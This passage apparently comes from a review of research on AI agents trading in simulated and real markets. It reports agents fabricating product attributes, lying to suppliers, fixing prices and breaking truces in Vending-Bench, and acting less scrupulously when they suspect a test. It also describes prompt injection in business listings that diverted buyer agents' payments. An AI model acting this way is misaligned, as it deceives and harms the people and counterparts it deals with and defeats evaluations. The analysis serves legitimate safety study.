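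It is hard to judge whether the deception increased earnings, because the experiment did not include a seller that described poor cars honestly. The false identities earned far less than honest sellers, but they had only poor cars to sell.

### Why lies about quality may pay more than lies about cost

One explanation fits much of this evidence, although no study here tests it directly. A buyer haggling over a bag of rice already knows what the rice is worth to it. A lie about the seller's costs can change only the buyer's guess about how low the seller will go, which the buyer can test with another offer. If a seller claims it cannot go below $2.30 and then accepts $2.00, the lie has failed. A seller that claims a cost above the buyer's limit also risks losing the sale.

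A buyer that can't inspect the goods before paying can't expose a lie about their quality by making counteroffers. In Lei and colleagues' market, the seller also risked nothing by exaggerating, because the price was fixed and every item sold.

The pattern has exceptions. Wang and colleagues' optimised opponents made false claims in two-party talks and earned large profits, though the experiment did not isolate the effect of the lies. In *Agent Bazaar*, quality was also unknown until after the sale, yet ratings helped keep the deceiver's revenue low. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the buyer has any independent evidence before it pays, rather than on whether it haggles.

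The experiments also used different models, goods and rules, any of which could explain the contrast. A direct test would use the same agents and goods throughout, have the seller lie about its cost in some negotiations and about quality in others, and compare both with an honest seller that asks the same price.

### Penalties based on complaints

The simplest remedy is to tell seller agents to be honest, but this does not work reliably. In a shorter test by Tang and colleagues, one sentence asking Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned reduced their exaggeration to a mild level. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that merchants told to be honest while under competitive pressure invented product attributes to make their listings more attractive, with fabrication rates of 63% to 80% across models.

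A platform that runs software tools can check claims against its own records, and Tang and colleagues suggest showing those records to buyers. A shop platform usually can't check whether a jacket is waterproof. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that uses only customer complaints. It lowers a seller's reputation, a number *r* between 0 and 1, by

*P* = *c*(1 + *λr*) · max(0, *D* − *τ*)

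Here *D* is the complaint rate, *τ* is the rate the platform tolerates, *c* sets the overall severity of the penalty, and *λ* makes the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations.

The tolerance protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Suppose these complaints lower an honest seller's reputation by 0.05 each round, and the seller recovers a fifth of its missing reputation each round. Without a tolerance, its reputation would settle at 0.75. Yang and colleagues set *τ* at about 0.075, so a seller with complaints from 7% of its buyers loses no reputation.

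The simulation assumes that buyers are less likely to complain about a seller with a good reputation, so it penalizes trusted sellers more harshly to compensate. With *λ* at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of zero.

Yang and colleagues measured harm as the share of buyers who made a worse choice because of a false claim, plus the share of sales that honest merchants lost to mistaken complaints. With all four models, the penalty led to less harm than any other policy they compared. It protected buyers by reducing the sales of low-rated liars, even if they kept lying.

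To make the merchants themselves more honest, the researchers added a note to a merchant's instructions whenever its reputation fell, telling it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. Merchants that lost sales by lying fabricated much less after this, but merchants whose reputation stayed high whatever they did kept fabricating. Together, the penalty and the note closed most of the gap between an unregulated market and one in which the platform knows the truth.

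The experiment doesn't test whether buyer agents would detect the false claims, because its simulated buyers simply preferred listings with more attractive attributes. The note is also part of the merchant's own software, so a dishonest owner could remove it. The penalty works only if sellers keep their identities, because a seller that can easily open a new account can escape its bad reputation, as the deceiver in *Agent Bazaar* did.

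## Simulated marketplaces with manipulative traders

A buyer that refuses a bad offer in a two-party negotiation goes without the goods, but in a market it can buy from someone else, so refusing costs it only the difference between that offer and the next best one. But a market gives a manipulative seller more targets, because one false description can reach every buyer that searches for the product. If those buyers run on the same model, a trick that works on one will probably work on the others.

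### How Microsoft's market works

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built. In its larger version, 100 agents shop on behalf of customers and 300 sell on behalf of businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors.

One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches the market and messages restaurants that look suitable. A restaurant's agent can answer questions and send an order proposal that lists dishes and prices. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

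The customer's gain from a purchase is

*U* = *V* · *F* − *P*

where *V* is what the order is worth to the customer and *P* is the price. *F* is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer that pays $11 gains $11 at a suitable restaurant and loses $11 at one without live music.

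Even with no manipulative sellers, more choice made customers worse off. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than 100, and its customers still did worse than with a short list.

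### Fake awards, invented reviews and prompt injection

The researchers then tested what happened when a business put manipulative claims in its public description. The control description was an honest advertisement that praised the food. One manipulative version appealed to authority with fake credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide. Another used social proof, with invented reviews and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers. A third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The last two used prompt injection, one basic and one stronger.

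Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* measured the average number of payments, out of a possible three, that went to the manipulative business. The table combines findings from the paper and an accompanying article.

| Customers' model | Effect of false claims | Effect of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Small | Small |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Small | Stronger form diverted some payments |
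| GPT-4o | Some extra payments | Diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More extra payments | Diverted all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | More extra payments | Diverted all payments |

With the first three models, the manipulative business usually received less than one payment. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash under the stronger injection, which apparently cut the number of payments the honest restaurants received to 1.6. A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases to provide much evidence about manipulation.

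The size of most effects is hard to judge because Bansal and colleagues show most payments, including those in the control, only in a chart. The control payments are needed as a baseline. If three equally suitable restaurants compete for three orders, an honest one can expect to get one, so a manipulative restaurant that also gets one has gained nothing.

The two accounts also disagree about which models resisted manipulation. The text of Microsoft's article names Claude Sonnet 4 as the fully resistant model, but the article's chart and the paper both name Sonnet 4.5. A caption in the article describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the paper groups both as resistant, so the result for GPT-4.1 is uncertain.

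The test measured payments rather than harm. A customer whose agent falls for a fake award may still get the right meal at a fair price, and the loss then falls on the honest restaurants. A two-party test cannot detect this loss because it includes no honest competitor.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o was more than a year old when the researchers tested it. The complete diversion of payments is best read as evidence of how older and smaller models behaved. Newer models can still choose badly, as buyers running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did when Gemini sellers exaggerated what their software tools could do. The manipulative descriptions were also fixed texts that nobody had optimised against a particular model.

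### Agents usually bought from whoever answered first

In a separate test without manipulation, Bansal and colleagues recorded whether customers' agents chose the first, second or third proposal they received. Choosing at random would give each position a third of the purchases.

| Customers' model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
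| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for the first proposal, choosing it in 60% of its purchases from contractors and the third in 13.3%. All these figures are multiples of one fifteenth, so each model probably made only about 15 purchases. That is too few to rank the models, but a preference this strong is very unlikely to be due to chance.

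Many of these agents took the first acceptable proposal and paid before they had another offer to judge. Bansal and colleagues give this explanation, but they also describe the pattern as anchoring, which doesn't fit these cases because an anchor influences how an agent judges later offers.

This habit is harmless when all offers are equally good, but it costs the customer money when a better one arrives later. It rewards businesses for answering quickly instead of improving their prices or service. It may also explain part of the harm from long lists of search results, because an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor proposal first.

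The bias can also distort a test of manipulation. A manipulative business that happens to answer first may win the sale even if its false claims had no effect. Researchers therefore need to use the same reply order in the manipulation and control runs, or randomise it in both. A dishonest seller could combine a fast reply with a false claim, but the experiments did not test the two together.

Resisting manipulation and comparing offers are evidently different skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulative description but still bought from the first business to reply in 14 of about 15 purchases. A simple rule in the agent's software that blocks payment until several proposals arrive or a deadline passes might fix this without a better model.

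### A second-hand market with 100 agents

In Microsoft's market, neither side learned from earlier purchases. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market in which agents trade for weeks and build up reputations. Each market has 100 agents, and every agent both buys and sells goods taken from real eBay listings. The agents advertise items, exchange messages, haggle, arrange meetings or shipments, and rate one another.

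The researchers first ran three markets for 30 simulated days under ordinary instructions, which told agents to seek a profit but not to lie. All the agents in a market used the same model. The table shows the number of failures that reached an outcome, such as a double promise after which both sales went through or one buyer's deal fell apart.

| Failure | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4-mini |
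|---|---|---|---|
| Promised one item to several buyers | 141 | 144 | 65 |
| Confirmed a deal before the meeting or delivery | 88 | 321 | 49 |
| Exposed personal information or moved payment off the platform | 49 | 8 | 76 |
| Advertised an item the seller did not have | 28 | 17 | 37 |
| Overstated an item's condition | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **All failures** | **306** | **490** | **229** |
| **Deals agreed** | **1,342** | **1,047** | **818** |

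Nobody had told these agents to exploit anyone. The most common failure among GPT-5.5 agents was promising the same item twice. The platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so the seller has to track its own promises. It can see its accepted deals, but no label marks an item as taken. In one later run, a GPT-5.5 seller with a single tablet promised it to one buyer for $27, offered it to another as a backup, and confirmed both sales. The seller described the double sale as a problem in its own notes.

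DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main weakness as a buyer was confirming before it had the item, which makes it easy for a dishonest seller to cheat. It did this in about 31% of its deals, compared with 7% for GPT-5.5 and 6% for GPT-5.4-mini.

### The same market with hostile traders

The researchers then copied each market as it stood on day 30 and ran the copies for seven more days. In every copy, the same 20 agents switched to one of five test models, while the other 80 kept the original one. The 20 agents worked under one of three conditions:

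- They had only the ordinary instructions.
- They also had deadlines, which required at least three sales in five days and two purchases in three days.
- They also had instructions to take money from other traders, for example by advertising goods they did not own or overstating an item's condition.

The study has 45 runs, one for each combination of three markets, five models and three conditions. Every run in a given market starts with the same people, goods and trading histories, so a difference between the hostile and ordinary runs comes from the instructions or from chance. The hostile agents are the ones being tested, so the study mainly measures how much harm each model does when its owner asks for it.

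A sale counts as bad if both sides confirmed it but the seller did not have the item or had overstated its condition. The table gives bad sales as a share of all sales the 20 agents agreed to. The last column shows how many false listings they tried to post in the ordinary and hostile runs.

| Model of the 20 agents | Ordinary | Deadlines | Hostile | False listings, ordinary → hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
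| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 10.6% | 16.2% | 12 → 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 17.4% | 16.3% | 24 → 24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 14.3% | 31.1% | 2 → 156 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 15.8% | 41.4% | 1 → 358 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 11.7% | 55.5% | 4 → 746 |
| **All five** | **15.4%** | **13.8%** | **33.4%** | **43 → 1,289** |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini hardly changed their behaviour when given hostile instructions. These were added to the ordinary instructions, which still prohibited lying, and both models mostly kept to the original rules. Runs with a "hostile" GPT-5.5 therefore provide little evidence about whether its trading partners could have resisted a real cheat. GPT-5.4, an older model in the same family, did cheat on a large scale.

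The mix of bad sales also changed. Across all five models, sales whose only problem was that the seller overstated the item's condition rose from 2 under ordinary instructions to 121. Sales of goods the seller had never held rose from 13 to 73, and sales of items already sold to someone else rose from 126 to 176. Most bad sales under ordinary instructions therefore came from poor record-keeping, but false claims accounted for most of the increase.

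Deadlines had a milder effect. The number of deals the agents agreed rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and their attempts to promise an item twice rose from 71 to 107, but the overall share of bad sales did not increase.

The 80 other agents in each copy give some indication of how ordinary traders on each model fared. When the 20 became hostile, the share of bad sales among these 80 rose by about 16 percentage points in the GPT-5.5 market, 25 in the DeepSeek-V4-Pro market and 5 in the GPT-5.4-mini market. The three markets also had different goods and trading histories, so the smaller rise does not show that GPT-5.4-mini was the most careful buyer.

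### What the cheating earned

The researchers estimated the 20 agents' earnings but did not measure the victims' losses. Average weekly earnings rose from $20.19 per agent under ordinary instructions to $32.80 under hostile ones. Most of the increase came from sales of goods the seller had never held, which cost the seller nothing.

Those figures also give a rough minimum for the buyers' losses, assuming no refunds. Each condition covered 300 agents in total, so sellers earned about $3,050 from nonexistent goods in the hostile runs and about $340 in the ordinary ones. The estimate leaves out what buyers overpaid for goods in poor condition and what they paid for items that had already gone to someone else.

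The increase in earnings is uncertain. Its 95% interval is $3.78 to $22.76, but this excludes sales in which the item's recorded cost was more than ten times its price. With those sales included, the increase was not distinguishable from zero. Each combination also had only one run, so the interval does not reflect variation between runs.

### Buyers inspected goods that did not exist

Most of the buyers in the bad sales had inspected the item at the meeting before confirming the sale, so these sales are not good evidence that the buyers were gullible. The inspection tool returned a quality score stored with the advertisement instead of checking the seller's inventory. When the item did not exist, the software had drawn that score from the range the seller claimed. The result agreed with the seller's description in 16,357 of 16,396 inspections.

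Buyers usually reacted sensibly when an inspection revealed a problem. In the hostile runs, 38 inspections in deals involving one of the 20 agents showed that the item was in worse condition than the seller had stated. The buyers cancelled 31 of those deals and completed six.

The researchers therefore rescored the sales on the assumption that every inspection exposes the problem and that the buyer then refuses. Of the 370 bad sales in the hostile runs, only 14 would still have gone through. All 14 were shipments in the DeepSeek-V4-Pro market that the buyer had confirmed without inspecting. Average earnings came to $18.18 for hostile agents and $17.65 for ordinary ones, so cheating would have added almost nothing. GPT-5.4, which cheated the most, would have earned $6.85 a week instead of the $21.95 it made under ordinary instructions.

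This calculation gives an upper limit on how much inspection could help, because the agents never traded under the corrected rules and hostile sellers might have switched to shipments, which a buyer cannot inspect in advance. Still, the result suggests that a reliable check before payment could prevent much of the harm, even if buyers were no more suspicious.

The results on false reputation claims support the same conclusion. In the three 30-day markets, agents made 282 claims about their standing that the platform's records did not support, and no other agent acted on any of them. Traders in those markets could look up one another's profiles. In Microsoft's market, which had no ratings, false claims of popularity won extra payments from the weaker models. The two experiments used different models, so the profiles may not explain the difference.

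### Many attempts, few successes

Hostile GPT-5.4 agents posted 677 listings that overstated an item's condition, and only 107 of them (16%) led to a completed sale. That rate would be poor for a negotiator with one counterpart, who can lose the only available deal by lying. But a market seller whose lie fails can wait for the next buyer, and loses almost nothing by posting another listing.

A few prolific traders can also cause much of the harm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's hostile agents posted 86 listings for goods they did not have, and two of the 60 agents posted half of those listings. A platform could limit such harm by capping how many items a new or low-rated seller may advertise, in addition to using the ratings and warrants that helped in other simulated markets. BazaarBench is probably a weak test of reputation, because its seven days may be too short for bad ratings to affect a dishonest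 trader.

Competition limits how much one manipulative seller can take from a buyer that compares sellers and can check their claims. The agents in these markets often did neither. Some paid the first seller that replied, and others could check a claim only through an inspection that repeated it. Having many honest sellers in the market does little to protect such buyers.

### A change of leader when prices were harder to set

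Markets can also be difficult for sellers when everyone in them is honest. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues at Visa (2026) tested 11 models as merchants in Bazaar, a simulated market unrelated to BazaarBench.

The merchant sells to 24 customers and competes with three programmed rivals. In each round it offers every customer a product with three features, each at one of five levels, and names a price. Each customer picks the offer whose value to them most exceeds its price. The merchant does not know what customers value and sees only which offer won and at what price.

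Each rival specialises in one feature, which it can supply at the highest level for $74.80, compared with $79 for the model. The model's advantage is that it can combine all three features in one product, while each rival always offers only its own. A rival raises its price to a customer after winning and lowers it after losing. Between rounds 31 and 40, half of the customers change their preferences without warning.

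Ahmed and colleagues also ran two shorter tests. In one, which they call "adversarial pricing", good features cost more and customers are satisfied with less, so a specialist has the natural advantage with two thirds of the customers. In the other, all the customers want several features, which favours the model. The table shows average profits.

| Merchant | Main test | Adversarial pricing | Favourable customers |
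|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,976 | $202 | $3,916 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | $297 | $4,160 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | $234 | $1,320 |

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.6 won fewer sales than Gemini 3.1 Pro (68% against 78%) but earned more on each one ($2.39 against $1.83). Under adversarial pricing, Gemini won more sales and earned more on each one, and Opus fell to third place.

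The researchers connect the reversal to how the two models plan. Opus kept long lists of customers and prices, with instructions to itself not to change them. Gemini wrote short notes about the customers it was still losing and what to try next. In a market where specialists usually win, a merchant makes money by noticing when a rival has raised its price too far, and a merchant following a fixed list would miss this. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by making Opus plan differently.

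The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it appears in the table. Opus and Gemini were not statistically distinguishable in the main test, so the original lead may have been due to chance. The adversarial test had only three runs of 30 rounds, compared with ten runs of about 80 rounds in the main test, and Ahmed and colleagues treat it only as supporting evidence.

Opus also ran at a lower effort setting in the two shorter tests. In the main test, it earned $2,570 at a still lower setting, slightly less than Gemini. In a short trial of the main market, Opus captured 28.7% of the available profit at the setting used in the adversarial test, while Gemini captured 31.0%. The change of setting could therefore explain part of the apparent reversal.

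The two markets differed in costs, number of customers, customer preferences and whether those preferences changed, and any of these differences could have changed the ranking. The word "adversarial" is also misleading here, because the rivals followed the same programmed pricing rule in both markets and none of them lied, threatened or tried to manipulate the model. The profits therefore don't show how either model would handle a hostile counterpart.

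The result suggests that the best merchant in one market may not be the best in a harder one. A newer version of a model can also earn less than an older one. Claude Opus 4.7 earned at most $1,492 in the main test, about half as much as its predecessor. To test whether hostile rivals change the ranking, researchers would have to keep the customers, costs and model settings the same and change only the rivals' behaviour, for instance by letting one make false claims about its product.

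## Model-against-model business contests and trials with people

Unlike the programmed rivals in Bazaar, language models that run competing businesses can lie to one another and break promises without being told to. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems run businesses, has built the best-known such contests around a simulated vending machine.

### A year of running a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and manages one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches for wholesalers, orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays a location fee of $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent falls more than ten days behind on payments. It is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

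Some of the simulated suppliers are designed to be adversarial, quoting unreasonable prices or using bait-and-switch tactics. Honest suppliers also try to get as much as they can, and any supplier may go out of business.

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents, usually four, at the same location. They compete for the same customers and can see one another's prices and stock. They can also exchange private emails, money and goods, but each agent's score depends only on its own profit. According to Inc. Russia, the agents in one series knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were. They could complain about one another to management, which never intervened.

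### Money sent to scam suppliers

Suppliers exploited the agents in these contests more clearly than rival agents did. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Claude Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership". That is most of a good year's earnings, since Opus 4.7 finished its solo runs with an average of $10,937.

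These payments were clear mistakes, since refusing would have cost nothing. But the ratio of thirty is a poor guide to the size of the typical loss, because Opus 4.7 may have lost almost nothing. Opus 4.8 also haggled less well, accepting supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

Memory may have been part of the problem. At its maximum reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as at the "High" setting. That text filled its working memory, so the software had to condense its record of earlier events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suggests that the agent forgot things as a result. An agent that forgets a supplier's last trick could easily fall for it again. Opus 4.8 did much better at the "High" setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

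Besides forgetting, lower robustness may be part of the explanation. In the system card for Opus 4.8, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent tasks, including resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed that gap in practice, but the vending agent had to judge its suppliers by itself.

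Too much trust also hurt an earlier model, GPT-5.1. Futurism describes a run in which it paid a supplier before receiving an order specification. Newer models earn far more, with GPT-6 Astra averaging $15,515 by September 2026, but a final balance doesn't show how much an agent lost to fraud.

The agents also deceived suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00. The new supplier matched the invented price, which saved the agent 35 cents a can. An honest request for $1.00 might also have worked, but nobody tested that.

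### What rival agents wrote to one another

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between rivals in 20 Arena runs. Thirteen models took part, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, both of which now have successors. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception and collusion.

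The researchers called an email misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices or otherwise limit competition. They counted such emails even if they had no effect. A language model sorted the emails and extracted factual claims, and a program then compared the claims with the simulator's records. Joint orders to meet a supplier's minimum did not count as collusion.

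By this definition, 12.6% of the emails (about 325) were misaligned, with a 95% interval of 8.9% to 16.6%. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 runs, and 59 of the 79 agents sent at least one. About 65% of these emails contained false claims, and about 21% involved collusion. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and they varied more between versions from the same company than between company averages.

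Two judges from other model families gave similar overall rates, 11.5% and 10.4%, but language models can agree and still be wrong. The first judge agreed with one researcher's hand labels on 46 of 50 emails. Its reported error rates imply that it caught only four of the seven emails the researcher considered misaligned. The later check against the records could catch some of the emails it missed, but only those that made a claim the program could test.

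Much of the misaligned email was collusive rather than an attack on its recipient. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share its supplier contacts. If both had kept to those prices, the recipient could have gained at the customers' expense. Without the collusive emails, the rate falls to about 10%.

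The false claims were not necessarily lies either. Most were about past events, mainly payments and deliveries of goods. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of the emails with false claims, and found no confirmed intent to deceive in any of them. The summaries are incomplete, so some of these agents may still have known their claims were false. In another 69 emails that had passed the other checks, the reasoning did show that the agents knowingly misrepresented the facts.

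Poor record-keeping explains some of the errors, as it did for the double sales in BazaarBench. No tool listed past transfers of goods, so agents had to rely on their own memory and notes to track them. Agents could check any payment in their bank records, yet in 73% of the false payment claims the agent had looked at its record within the previous simulated day.

### Did the emails harm anyone?

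The main results don't estimate how much recipients lost because of the emails. Many of the false claims were easy to expose, since an agent that reads "I have paid you" can check its bank balance before handing over any goods, but a recipient that didn't check could lose the goods. Researchers should be able to use the simulator's records to trace each false claim to the recipient's next payment, delivery or price change.

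Promises are a more direct risk. Agents delivered on only 31.5% of the promises of money or goods they made in ordinary emails, compared with 56.9% of those in misaligned emails. Some of the unfulfilled promises may have been offers that the other side never accepted. Even so, an agent that pays in advance because of a promise in an ordinary email takes a considerable risk, and software that flags only manipulative emails would not protect it.

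Agents were more likely to send a counterpart a misaligned email if that counterpart had recently sent them one. The odds were 1.65 times as high, so an agent with a 10% chance of sending a misaligned email would have about a 15.5% chance after receiving one. When the researchers compared each agent only with itself, the odds ratio fell to 1.42 but remained statistically significant.

This pattern may reflect cooperation rather than retaliation. An agent that accepts a price-fixing proposal also sends a misaligned email, so the exchange counts as misconduct answered with misconduct. Two agents arguing over the same missing payment could also each make a false claim about it. To separate provocation from agreement, researchers would have to count replies to threats and deception separately from replies to cartel proposals. Li and colleagues describe the result as an association because they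 did not control who received which email.

They also found no sign that stronger models aimed such emails at weaker ones. The test measured strength by each model's rank when it ran a business alone. With one of the other judges, the 95% interval included odds 2.5 times as high for a given gap in rank, so a substantial effect is still possible. The test measured whom the agents targeted, but a skilled agent can take more from a weaker one without making false claims.

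### Price agreements that collapsed

Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. It competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

In a game that Inc. Russia describes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, $0.65 above cost. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched the lower price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

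Cheating was profitable because customers in the Arena almost always chose the cheapest option. If three machines share 30 sales a day equally at $2.15, each earns $6.50. If one cuts its price by a cent and wins all 30 sales, it earns $19.20 and the others earn nothing. Once everyone charges $2.14, each machine earns $6.40. Responding quickly therefore limited the loss to about a day's sales, and matching the lower price cost Opus 5 almost nothing.

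Kimi K3 responded much later in another game. Opus 5 dropped an agreement and did not tell Kimi for a week, and TechFeed reports that both rivals undercut Kimi during that time. In the example above, a week without sales would cost a machine $45.50, compared with $6.50 for a single day.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, by Andon's count, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Judging which model was the least reliable would also require the number of agreements each made, since a model that makes more agreements has more to break.

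In the five games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing, but it finished behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted its proposals, and Opus 4.8, which sometimes did. As in the repeated games, an agent that depends on a rival's restraint can lose to one that made no promises.

A rival's honesty can also change from one version to the next. In the tests published in September, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never colluded. Earlier GPT models had not lied to suppliers in Andon's tests, but GPT-6 Sol did.

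### Why solo and Arena balances are not a payoff gap

Andon Labs runs the same models alone and against one another, but the difference between a model's two balances is not necessarily due to its competitors. The table compares the three models in the September tests. Each ran a business alone six times, and all three then competed in four Arena games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
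|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

When an agent enters the Arena, it has to share customers and lower its prices when a rival undercuts it, so it would earn less even if every rival were honest. It can also gain, for example by selling goods to a rival that has run out. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. Those sales may still have helped the buyers if their machines would otherwise have been empty.

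The solo game also can't serve as a baseline for dealing with ordinary partners, because it already contains suppliers that try to cheat. An agent that is easy to defraud has a low balance in both versions, so the difference between them hides its weakness. Opus 5.5 had the smallest drop in the table, but it also had the lowest solo balance.

Li and colleagues made the same comparison for 12 models. The models' average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 in the Arena, and nine of the 12 earned less with competitors. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers do not attribute it to false claims or manipulation. To do so, they would need Arena games in which an honest agent selling the same goods at the same prices replaces one rival.

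The small number of games adds to the uncertainty. Opus 5.5 finished third when playing alone and second in the Arena, where it beat Grok 4.7 by only $164 over four games. Inc. Russia reports that Andon's researchers see the contests as a source of observations rather than a firm basis for ranking models by reliability.

### Agents that suspected a test

These contests last long enough for an agent to encounter late deliveries, angry customers and bankrupt suppliers, which makes them more like commerce than a ten-round price negotiation is. They also give the agent time to detect that it is in a simulation.

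The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes an extreme case from November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from a paper about it, including that each product has a reference price and a set price sensitivity. When a supplier went bankrupt, the agent suspected a trap. It also treated customers' complaints as exam questions and doubted that its trading partners were real.

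It also haggled weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth. Its suspicion was partly correct, since the test includes dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. If suspicion caused the small orders, the agent lost money by being too careful with honest suppliers, the opposite of Opus 4.8's mistake. But the account does not establish that, and a weak negotiator might have ordered and haggled the same way without any suspicion.

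Agents can also act less scrupulously when they recognize that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were only part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 declined one price-fixing scheme because it thought the rules might penalize it. The same models might be more honest with real counterparts, or just more careful to avoid getting caught. Lukas Petersson, Andon's co-founder, argues that nobody has yet shown that models distinguish a game from real life as reliably as people do.

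### Real goods in an office market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their real belongings for them in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell, what they hoped to buy and how the agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. It posted advertisements, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging platform without consulting the employee.

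The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees did not know about this difference, or which copy would decide the real exchange. The copy that did had only Opus agents, which made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

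Random assignment is a major advantage over the vending contests. Owners with nicer things to sell were no more likely to get Opus than Haiku, so this would not explain any better prices that Opus agents got. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
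|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average item sold for about $20, so the price differences amount to 12% or 13%. The same broken folding bicycle sold between the same two people for $65 when an Opus agent represented the seller and $38 when a Haiku agent did. The price estimates are less reliable than the number of deals because only goods that sold have a price. If Opus was better at finding eager buyers, part of its price advantage came from its choice of partner rather than its haggling.

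The Opus agents had no general instruction to exploit anyone, so their advantage resembles that of the strong models in simulated consumer trade.

### Did people notice a worse deal?

People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result when they saw both sets of purchases and sales.

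That split is too close to even to show a preference, but the trial was also too small to show indifference. If 61% of all such people preferred the Opus result, as 17 of these 28 did, a trial of this size would detect the preference only about one time in six. The two results also contained different goods, so someone who wanted a particular snowboard might sensibly prefer the market where they got it, even if they paid a few dollars more.

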